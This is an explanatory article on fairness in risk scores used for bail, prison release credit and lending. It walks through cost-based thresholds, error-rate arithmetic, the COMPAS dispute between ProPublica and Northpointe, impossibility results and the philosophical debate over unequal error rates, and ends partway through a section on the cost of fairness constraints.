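# Fairness in criminal justice and credit risk scores: sensitive attributes and the costs of thresholds

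## How a risk score becomes a decision

A risk score is a number that indicates how likely a person is to have a bad outcome, such as a new arrest, a missed court date or a loan default. Developers build one from the records of people whose outcomes they know, by finding which facts, such as age, past convictions or missed payments, were associated with the bad outcome. Some scores are probabilities, such as a 12% chance of default, while others are points or bands that rank people by risk without giving a probability.

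American courts commonly use risk scores at bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. One such score is the Public Safety Assessment, which *Our Work*, a page by its maintainer Advancing Pretrial, calls the most widely used of its kind. According to *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*, the funder Arnold Ventures built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions to estimate how likely a defendant is to appear in court and to engage in new criminal activity before trial. Media Mobilizing Project's *National Tools*, a count from around 2019 and 2020, found it in at least five states and 59 counties, and found that over 60% of the US population lived somewhere that used a pretrial score. Probation departments also score the people they supervise, prisons score inmates, and lenders score applicants.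 Some public agencies use a score to decide whom to offer help.

### Drawing the line

The US Federal Bureau of Prisons scores its inmates with a tool called PATTERN, described in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). The tool adds up points for factors such as age, criminal history, past violence, misconduct in prison and completed programmes. On the men's scale for general recidivism (any rearrest, except for minor traffic offences, or return to federal custody within three years), totals run from −22 to 109. Men with 39 points or fewer are classed as minimum or low risk, and those with 40 or more as medium or high risk. Eligible inmates rated minimum or low risk on both this scale and a separate one for violence can earn 15 days of credit towards release for every 30 days of successful programme work, while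 other eligible inmates can earn 10.

A man with 39 points and a man with 40 pose almost the same risk, but the prison treats them differently because 40 is the threshold, the score at or above which the decision changes. Any yes-or-no decision based on a score needs a threshold. Statistics alone cannot set it, because how risky somebody is and how much risk is too much are separate questions. PATTERN's thresholds are a political appointee's choice as well as a technical one, and the US attorney general changed them on both general scales in April 2022.

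### Two kinds of error

Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants before trial and 200 of them are arrested again. The base rate (the share of a group that has the bad outcome) is then 20%. A risk score, with some threshold, had flagged 280 of the 1,000 as high risk.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 120 (true positives) | 80 (false negatives) | 200 |
| No new arrest | 160 (false positives) | 640 (true negatives) | 800 |
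| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the bad outcome whom the score flags, here 160 of 800, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the bad outcome whom the score does not flag, here 80 of 200, or 40%. Of the 280 people flagged, 120 have the bad outcome, or about 43%.

The score flags one harmless defendant in five, but 57% of the defendants it flags are harmless, because harmless defendants outnumber the others four to one. People often confuse these two rates. A judge knows that a defendant was flagged but not whether the defendant is harmless, so the relevant figure is the 43% of flagged defendants who are not. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) calls the other 57% a "conditional use error" because it describes the score as officials use it.

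On PATTERN's general scale for men, the National Institute of Justice reports a false positive rate of 29% and a false negative rate of 30%, and 68% of the men classified as higher risk reoffended. For women, the false positive rate was 11% and the false negative rate was 64%. So women who did not reoffend were much less likely than men who did not reoffend to lose the extra credit, but most of the women who reoffended had been classified as lower risk.

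Everyone in that review had left prison, so the reviewers could see what each person did. This is often impossible, because a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, and a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

The word "positive" can be confusing in credit because papers define it differently. Berk and colleagues use it for the bad outcome because that outcome motivates the assessment, much as a positive medical test indicates disease. Some work on lending does the reverse. For example, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) treats acceptance as the positive decision, so its false positive is a loan that is not repaid. Below, "positive" always means the bad outcome, so in credit a false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is an approved borrower who defaults.

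### The threshold that costs least

Lowering the threshold catches more of the people who will have the bad outcome but also flags more of those who won't. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard way to choose it.

Let p be a person's probability of the bad outcome, C_FN the cost of a false negative and C_FP the cost of a false positive, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Leaving the person alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN, since it is a mistake only if the bad outcome happens. Acting (detaining, refusing) has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Acting is cheaper when

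p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, so the threshold is

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Only the cost ratio matters, meaning how many times worse one error is than the other. Doubling both costs leaves t where it was.

Suppose a court considers a missed crime four times as bad as a needless detention. Then the threshold is t = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20, and the court detains anyone with more than a 20% chance of committing the crime. Of five defendants exactly at that threshold, one would commit the crime and four would not. Detaining all five would prevent one crime and cause four needless detentions, which the court considers equally harmful in total. If instead a needless detention is four times as bad as a missed crime, t = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) discusses the same case and notes that a positive prediction then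 requires considerable certainty because false positives are so harmful.

Suppose a lender gains 500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 5,000 on a default. The lender breaks even when the risk of default is t = 500 / 5,500, or about 9%, because among eleven applicants at that risk, on average ten repay and one defaults, and the ten gains cancel the loss. A profit-seeking lender therefore refuses people who are 90% likely to repay, even when the score is accurate.

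Elkan also warns that costs should be measured from the same baseline. A well-known German credit dataset comes with a table that assigns a cost of 5 to approving a defaulter, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to either correct decision. But refusing any applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged, so the 1 is a forgone profit while the 5 is an actual loss. Counting only changes in cash gives the same threshold (1/6), and the table still compares two policies correctly if both face the same applicants. If the applicants differ, the table can misstate the difference between them. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves one good and one bad applicant and refuses one of each loses 4, while a bank whose four borrowers all repay gains 4. The true difference is 8, but the table gives 6.

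The weights given to the four outcomes can greatly affect decisions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) fitted a simple model of reoffending to data on COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use. The best threshold was 0.5 under one set of weights and 0.15 under another, and the same model led to more detentions at the lower threshold.

A cost ratio can also be calculated from the finished table of errors, but this can mislead. Berk and colleagues use this method when they say that 60 false positives against 20 false negatives makes one false negative "worth" three false positives. In their invented parole example, a group of 1,000 women produces 200 errors of each kind, a ratio of 1 to 1. For men, they double the number of failures and keep both error rates at 40%. This produces 400 false negatives and 200 false positives, so a false positive now appears twice as bad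 as a false negative. The ratio changed because the base rate did, even though nobody changed their view of the costs. A ratio that officials choose beforehand and put into the formula is a value judgement, whereas a ratio of error counts also depends on the make-up of the group.

### When detention always costs something

The formula above treats a correct detention as free, which is hard to defend. Jail harms the person inside it whether or not they would have committed a crime. Suppose that detention costs c for everyone detained and averts a harm h if the person would otherwise have offended. Detaining someone then costs c for certain and saves p × h on average, so it pays when p × h > c, that is, when

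p > c / h.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives this result from a general version of the rule that assigns a separate value to each of the table's four cells. If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of a detention, the threshold is 50%.

The two formulas give the same threshold when they use the same costs. Releasing somebody who then offends costs h, but detaining them would have cost c, so the net cost of the mistake is h − c. Putting C_FN = h − c and C_FP = c into Elkan's formula gives c / h. In the first example, where the crime is four times as harmful as the detention, this threshold is 25%, compared with 20% when correct detentions are treated as having no cost. If c is larger than h, the threshold is above 100%, so no probability is high enough to justify detention.

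Stevenson and Mayson's *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* provides a way to estimate c / h, using a survey in which people compared time in jail with being the victim of a crime. The median respondent rated one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. On those values, the threshold for detaining someone for a month to prevent an aggravated assault is 100%. Yet in a study of COMPAS, defendants in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to jail forty of them for a month to avert one such arrest. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people whose risk is high enough to justify detention on these values.

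Stevenson and Mayson's calculations leave out flight risk, public fear and the cost to the state, and arrest rates don't count violence that never leads to an arrest. Still, the gap between 2.5% and anything near 100% is so wide that correcting for these omissions seems unlikely to close it. The conclusion is more vulnerable to the objection that a defendant's suffering should count for less than a victim's. Many people hold this view, and a large enough discount makes c / h arbitrarily low. Stevenson and Mayson reply that the presumption of innocence forbids such a discount.

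### What the formula takes for granted

The p in the threshold formula must match how often the bad outcome actually occurs. Among people with a score of 0.20, about one in five must have that outcome. Points and bands do not meet this condition, and *To do or not to do* (2021) notes the same of any score that only ranks people. Nor does an overconfident model. If a model assigns 30% to defendants whose true rate is 15%, a court with a 20% threshold will detain all of them, although by its own costs it should release them all. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns against fixed cost thresholds for this reason. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes one remedy, which is to skip the formula, try each possible threshold on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total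 cost.

Even an accurate risk score predicts only what is recorded, and courts record arrests and convictions rather than crimes. Where police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests perfectly will overstate how much crime Black defendants commit. Corbett-Davies and Goel use the term "label bias" for error in the recorded outcome that differs by group. They see no easy solution, though predicting only violent arrests may help, since researchers think those records are less distorted.

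The formula also uses the same costs for everyone. A default on a large loan hurts a lender more than a default on a small one, and jail harms a single parent more than it harms many others. Strictly speaking, when costs vary, each person needs their own threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention the possibility that detaining Black defendants does more social harm than detaining white defendants, which might justify different thresholds by race.

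The threshold also depends on how well the intervention works. The c / h rule holds only if detention prevents the crime outright. If a supervision programme prevents only a fraction e of the crimes that would otherwise happen, the saving shrinks to p × e × h and the threshold rises to c / (e × h). If c is one tenth of h and the programme prevents half of those crimes, the threshold is 20% instead of 10%. If the programme does nothing, no level of risk justifies it. The decision should therefore depend on how much the intervention would change the outcome, which a high score does not establish.

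Corbett-Davies and Goel list further complications: decision-makers may dislike uncertainty, a lender may have more good applicants than money to lend, and one decision may change the value of others. They still regard a single threshold on good risk estimates as the natural place to start, and as fair in the sense that it holds everyone to the same standard.

### Comparing groups

People usually assess whether a score is fair between groups by drawing up the same table for each group and comparing the results. Most of the debate is about three families of measures.

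- **Calibration** means that people with the same score have the bad outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to. If 30% of white defendants with a score of 6 have a new arrest, so do 30% of Black defendants with a score of 6.
- **Equal error rates** means that the false positive rate, the false negative rate or both are the same in each group. Among defendants who would have stayed out of trouble, the court detains the same share of each.
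- **Equal selection rates**, also called demographic parity, means that the decision falls on the same share of each group, whatever their outcomes.

Calibration between groups is a weaker condition than the accuracy that the threshold formula needs. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a score could be calibrated between groups even if it rated the safest people as the riskiest. They also describe how a bank could discriminate with a calibrated score by basing it only on neighbourhood and ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the score is calibrated, and the bank can use it to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in riskier areas.

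Equal error rates have had more political influence. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a rewrite of the 2018 paper of the same title, reports that a 2019 Idaho bill would have required them of pretrial scores. The bill did not pass. A legislature that also wanted calibration would have had difficulty, because the two measures generally conflict when base rates differ between groups. In a simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a perfectly calibrated score gave two groups different error rates at every shared threshold.

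### How a sensitive attribute gets in

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic protected on legal or ethical grounds, such as race, sex, age or Indigenous identity. A model is called aware if it receives the attribute as an input and blind if it does not. This distinction leaves out several other ways the attribute can affect a decision, most of which PATTERN illustrates.

PATTERN uses age as a direct input and gives it heavy weight. Growing older accounted for 32% of the average fall in men's general scores between their first and last assessments. PATTERN scores men and women on separate scales, each with its own points and cut points. The usual argument for separate scales is that in many places women reoffend less than men with similar records, so a shared scale overstates women's risk. An agency could instead keep one scale and set a different threshold for each group.

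Race is not an input to PATTERN. Reviewers use data on race only to audit the results, and they need it to check whether race still predicts reoffending among people with the same score. On the general scales, Black, Hispanic and Asian people reoffended less often than white people with equal scores, so the tool overstated their risk relative to white people.

A model can also use a sensitive attribute in training but not in scoring. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) trains credit models with a penalty for unequal results between groups, and also weights missed defaults more heavily. Computing such a penalty requires each past borrower's group during training, but the finished model can score new applicants without that information.

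A sensitive attribute can also affect a score through a proxy, without anyone deciding that it should. A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a sensitive attribute, as a postcode does about race in a segregated city. In PATTERN's data, criminal history is a proxy for race: 33% of white men fell into the lowest band of criminal history points, against 12% of Black men. Berk and colleagues say that a prior record can "bake in" earlier unjust treatment by police, courts and other institutions. Proxies are hard to remove because nearly every useful predictor has some correlation with race or sex, and criminal history is also among the better predictors of future arrests.

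American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, and how strongly it restricts each varies between courts, employers and lenders. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group more without sufficient justification, as when the Duke Power Company required a high school diploma that had little to do with the work.

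Equalising error rates across groups can conflict with applying the same threshold to everyone. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) observes that equalising false positive rates requires different thresholds for different groups. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026), which looks for thresholds that balance safety, workload and equity, allows only one threshold for everybody, arguing that group-specific thresholds could amount to disparate treatment.

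## COMPAS in Broward County

Much of the debate about fair risk scores goes back to a dispute over COMPAS. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica argued that the score was biased against Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe (now called equivant), replied that it worked equally well for Black and white defendants. Both sides used the same records from Broward County, Florida, and agreed about most of the numbers, but disagreed about which ones measure fairness.

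*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opens with two arrests for petty theft. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with four juvenile misdemeanours, and a friend had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools. On COMPAS's risk scale of 1 to 10, Borden scored 8 and Prater scored 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics. Because two cases prove little about a score, the reporters also checked thousands of others.

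### ProPublica's test

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses scores that the sheriff's office supplied for everyone it assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county mainly uses COMPAS to decide on pretrial release. They then matched names and dates of birth to criminal records up to 1 April 2016, and estimated from a sample that about 4% of the matches were wrong. They counted a person as reoffending if that person was arrested again within two years of the assessment, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. The main comparison covered 7,214 people.

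Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica set its threshold at 5, so medium and high scores counted as "flagged", because Northpointe's guide for practitioners says that supervision agencies take more interest in those scores. The error rates therefore describe ProPublica's rule, not the decisions Broward judges made.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
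|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS flagged Black defendants who did not reoffend almost twice as often as white defendants who did not, and it missed white reoffenders much more often than Black reoffenders. Raising the threshold to 8 reduced the false positive rates to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants but increased the ratio between them. A separate COMPAS score for violent crime had false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

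ProPublica also ran a regression to see whether other differences between the groups explained the scores. It estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same sex and age band who had similar criminal histories and the same later behaviour.

### Northpointe's reply

equivant's *Response to ProPublica* argues that the error rates were misleading because they ignored base rates. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The response says the proper tests were whether COMPAS was equally accurate for both groups and whether a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in both.

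COMPAS roughly passed these tests, even on ProPublica's figures. One measure of accuracy is how often, in a pair of defendants, the one who reoffended had the higher score. This was about 62% for both races. Flagged defendants also reoffended at similar rates, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, compared Black and white defendants at each of the ten scores and found that COMPAS appeared well calibrated. Among people with low scores, however, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended, so if anything COMPAS slightly understated the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones.

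COMPAS did not use race as an input. Its questionnaire has 137 items, which officials fill in from records and the defendant's answers. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, says the questions cover prior arrests, crime among friends and family, employment, housing, substance use and personality. One question asks how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, regard questions like this as direct proxies for socioeconomic status, which differs by race.

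It is unclear how much these answers affect the risk scores. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. Northpointe's documentation says that the violence score combines age, age at first arrest, past violence, past noncompliance, and problems with work and education. But the company keeps the full calculation secret, so a defendant cannot check it. Rudin and colleagues found people in the Broward data who had long records of serious charges but the lowest possible violence score, and they suspect that wrong or missing inputs were the cause.

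### Why both sides' figures could be right

COMPAS flagged 805 Black defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica divided that number by the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend and got 45%. Northpointe's approach divides it by the 2,174 Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged and gets 37%. For white defendants, the same calculations give 23% and 41%. Both sides' arithmetic is correct, but COMPAS looks worse for Black defendants on the first measure and slightly worse for white defendants on the second.

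Chouldechova showed that the two kinds of figure constrain each other. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who have the bad outcome. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score flags a fraction 1 − FNR of them, which gives pN(1 − FNR) true positives. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, so a PPV of 0.6 means two false positives for every three true ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

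Suppose that a score has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, where the base rate is 50%, the score flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags about 233 of the other 500 people, a false positive rate of about 47%. In the second group, where the base rate is 30%, it flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 140 of the other 700 people, a false positive rate of 20%. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

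The Broward figures show much the same pattern. If COMPAS had the same PPV and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. No score with that PPV and false negative rate for both groups could have avoided a large gap in false positive rates.

Chouldechova thinks the gap can still do harm. If a flag added 30 days in jail, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend on average about six days longer in jail than white defendants who would not have, and the difference among reoffenders would be about the same. Longer criminal records don't fully explain the gap. Among people charged only with misdemeanours, Chouldechova found higher false positive rates for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar numbers of prior offences. Where a high score brings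 a penalty, Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be right to equalise error rates, even though the score would then usually stop meaning the same thing for each group. If a high score brought help instead, the same gap would mean extra help for the group with the higher base rate.

Chouldechova argues that a calibrated score must have the same PPV in each group. That is true of a score with only two values, but with ten values, one group's flagged members might mostly score just above the threshold and the other's far above it, which would give the groups different PPVs. The identity still holds, and the PPVs in Broward were close, but the identity alone does not show that calibration conflicts with equal error rates.

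### The impossibility theorem

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a conflict among three conditions on scores that are meant as probabilities. The conflict involves calibration directly and does not depend on a threshold.

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, every score matches the actual rate of the bad outcome.
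- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the bad outcome get the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the bad outcome get the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions correspond to equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates. By the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

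The proof starts from the total of the scores. If a score is calibrated, ten people with a score of 0.3 contribute 3 to the total, and on average three of them have the bad outcome. The same holds at every other score, so the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the bad outcome. The group's average score therefore equals its base rate p. Now let y be the average score of people who have the bad outcome and x the average score of everyone else. Then

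p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 30% again, if y is 0.6, x must be 0.4 in the first group and about 0.17 in the second. Only y = 1 and x = 0 satisfy both equations, which means predicting everyone's outcome with certainty. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and the conflict disappears. Giving everyone the base rate as their score then meets all three conditions, although that score can't be used to tell people apart.

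Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a judge's estimates and to a model that receives race as an input. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which condition to drop. A court could equalise error rates by giving up calibration or a single threshold, but this would lead to more crime or more detention.

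### Mistakes in ProPublica's analysis

Researchers used ProPublica's data for three years before anyone reported a serious problem with the follow-up period. The records ended on 1 April 2016, so only people assessed by 1 April 2014 had two full years of follow-up. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had applied this cutoff only to people who did not reoffend, although its *Technical Response to Northpointe* described its two-year regression as limited to people with two years of data. ProPublica's two-year file still contained 998 reoffenders assessed after April 2014, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36% to 45%.

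| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rates did not change because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and ProPublica had selected those people correctly. The false negative rates barely changed because the extra reoffenders had scores similar to those of the others. ProPublica's main finding therefore still held, and base rates still explained it, since the gap between the groups' base rates was about as wide as before. The correction did make COMPAS look like a worse predictor, since about half of the white defendants it flagged did not reoffend. Northpointe had also missed the mistake, and its rebuttal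 contains some of the same inflated figures.

The more damaging criticism was of ProPublica's regression, which adjusted for age by grouping defendants as under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45. Rudin and colleagues argue that these groups were too crude. COMPAS scores appear to fall steadily with age, and most steeply among the young. Black defendants in the data were also younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants. If a regression only partly adjusts for age, some of the effect of age can therefore appear as an effect of race.

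To test this, Rudin and colleagues tried to estimate how much age contributes to the score. They looked for the lowest raw score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history and no other risk factors, and treated the curve through those points as the effect of age. They subtracted this effect from each person's score and used criminal history, with and without race, to predict the remainder. Including race improved the predictions only slightly. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once one accounts for age and criminal history.

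This undermines ProPublica's claim that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than similar white defendants, but it does not establish the opposite. Rudin and colleagues had no access to the answers about work, education and drug use, and they acknowledge that only the developer could verify their reconstruction.

A simple rule predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. The gaps for COMPAS ran in the same direction but were about twice as large. So anyone who considers unequal error rates unfair in themselves must also consider this rule unfair, although it uses only age.

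### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

ProPublica's figures understandably troubled people. A Black defendant who would not have reoffended has done nothing to deserve a worse score than a white defendant who would not have reoffended either. Philosophers and lawyers have since debated whether the difference in error rates is evidence that somebody treated the Black defendant unfairly.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does. Hellman illustrates the difference with an invented test that predicts reoffending for two groups, the Greens and the Blues. About 75% of flagged people reoffend in each group, but the test flags 59% of the Greens who would not reoffend and only 8% of the Blues who would not.

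Hellman's preferred measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. For COMPAS it was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the mistakes tended to be too harsh on Black defendants and too lenient on white defendants. Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect that the data are biased (for instance, because arrests are a poor record of crimes) or that the score adds to an earlier injustice, not as unfair in themselves. Hellman's main remedy is a more accurate score, which might require including race as an input. For example, if unstable housing predicts reoffending better for white people than for Black people, a model that uses race can give housing less weight for Black defendants.

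Robert Long's *Fairness in machine learning* rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and with it the common idea that courts must trade one kind of fairness against another. One reason to doubt this measure is that a group's false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose the Broward police had arrested another 1,000 Black people for trivial offences, and COMPAS had correctly rated them all as low risk. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 29%. Yet every defendant COMPAS originally flagged would have kept the same score, and the extra arrests would hardly have made the system fairer.

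Hedden goes further and argues that none of the usual statistical measures is necessary for fairness, with the possible exception of calibration. In Hedden's imaginary case, each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could predict better.

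Suppose that Room A ends up with 12 people whose coins have a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 0.125 chance. Room B gets 10 people at 0.6 and 10 at 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels predict, each room has 10 heads and 10 tails, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in Room A and 40% in Room B, the false negative rate is 10% in Room A and 40% in Room B, and the PPV is 75% in Room A and 60% in Room B. Room B has more errors only because its coins are harder to predict. Nobody is treated unfairly because of their room, so Hedden concludes that unequal error rates cannot amount to unfairness.

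*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden's coin argument, written under the same title with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. A coin's label gives the chance for that particular coin, whereas COMPAS judges a defendant by how similar people behaved. According to the reply, these kinds of prediction differ morally, so a condition that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for people. Hedden accepts that race, unlike a room, is tied to historical oppression and affects the facts that go into a score. But his argument needs only one fair case with unequal error rates to show that equal rates are not always required. The coin case is much less informative about COMPAS because it leaves out the features in dispute there.

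Others question the special status of calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people don't regard a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and that algorithms should be held to the same standard. If so, courts could consider adjusting scores after they are calculated to narrow a gap in false positive rates. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose Spanning, a weaker condition than calibration that keeps some of its attractive properties. Spanning can be satisfied alongside equal error rates even when base rates differ.

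Hellman and Hedden disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hellman denies that unequal error rates are themselves unfair, and Hedden allows that they may be some evidence of unfairness, depending on the base rates and on how many cases are hard to classify. In Broward this evidence is weak, because Chouldechova's identity predicts a large gap in error rates from the base rates alone, whether or not the score has some other fault. It is more important to know why the recorded base rates differ, and in particular how far arrests reflect policing rather than crime, but this can't be determined from COMPAS scores and arrest records.

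A court can use a fair score unfairly. Hedden suggests that the best response to an unjust result may be to keep the predictions and change the decisions based on them, for example by denying bail at different levels of risk for different groups.

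## What equal error rates would cost in Broward County

ProPublica found a gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants, which a court could close by using a different threshold for each group. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues used the Broward records to estimate how much extra violent crime would follow. In their model, a court chooses whom to detain before trial to prevent as much violent crime as possible with a given number of detentions.

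### The best rule, with and without constraints

Suppose a court can detain 300 of 1,000 defendants. If it detains someone with a 10% chance of committing a violent crime and releases someone with a 40% chance, it could prevent more crime by swapping them, without detaining more people. No such swap is possible once every detained defendant is at least as risky as every released one. The court is then using one risk threshold for all defendants, whatever their race. The c / h rule also gives a single threshold for a court without a fixed number of places, as long as the cost of a detention and the harm of a crime are the same for everyone.

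A requirement to treat groups equally in some respect rules out some of these swaps. Corbett-Davies and colleagues considered three such requirements for Black and white defendants: equal detention rates, equal false positive rates, and equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions. They proved that the best rule under each one still uses thresholds, but that these generally have to differ by race. Under the third requirement, they also differ by number of prior convictions.

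The proof is least obvious for false positive rates. A court might detain some people with a 10% risk while releasing others in the same group with a 40% risk. Releasing two of the lower-risk people removes 1.8 expected false positives, and detaining three of the higher-risk people adds 1.8. The group's false positive rate stays the same, while the court detains one more person and prevents one more expected crime. If a detention does less harm than a violent crime, the court should keep making such exchanges until the group has a single threshold. But the argument doesn't require the two groups to have the same threshold.

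### Why one threshold produces unequal error rates

Consider two invented groups and a court that detains anyone with a risk above 25%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 40% risk | 600 | 300 |
| People with a 10% risk | 600 | 800 |
| Expected to commit a violent crime | 300 | 200 |
| Not expected to | 900 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 20% |

The court treats people with the same risk alike, but a harmless member of Group A is twice as likely to be in jail as a harmless member of the other group. This is because Group A has more people above the threshold, 60% of whom are harmless.

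To equalise the false positive rates and still detain 900 people, the court would have to release 120 of the people in Group A with a 40% risk and detain 120 of the people in Group B with a 10% risk. Both rates would then be 32%. The 120 people released would commit about 48 violent crimes, while detaining the other 120 would prevent about 12. That adds 36 crimes to the 140 that released people would commit under the single threshold.

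Economists call this problem inframarginality. The marginal defendant is the one right at the threshold, whose treatment shows what standard the court applies. Error rates also depend on defendants far above or below the threshold, so they can differ between groups even when the standard is the same. The idea comes from research on discrimination by people, such as police officers deciding whom to search. Researchers have to infer the threshold those people use, but they can observe an algorithm's threshold directly.

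Equal base rates don't remove the problem in Hedden's coin example, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues found the same in a simulation of two populations with equal average risk but more high-risk people in one.

### The estimates

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used data on 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County and counted an arrest for a violent crime within two years as the bad outcome. The model they fitted to the data without using race ranked pairs of defendants correctly 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the COMPAS violence score. Adding race did not improve their model.

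For each requirement, they looked for the thresholds that prevented as much violent crime as possible while detaining 30% of defendants, the share COMPAS rated medium or high risk. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, each time fitting the model on 70% of defendants and measuring the results on the rest.

| Requirement | Share of detainees who are low risk | Rise in violent crime by released defendants |
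|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates for similar records | 10% | 4% |

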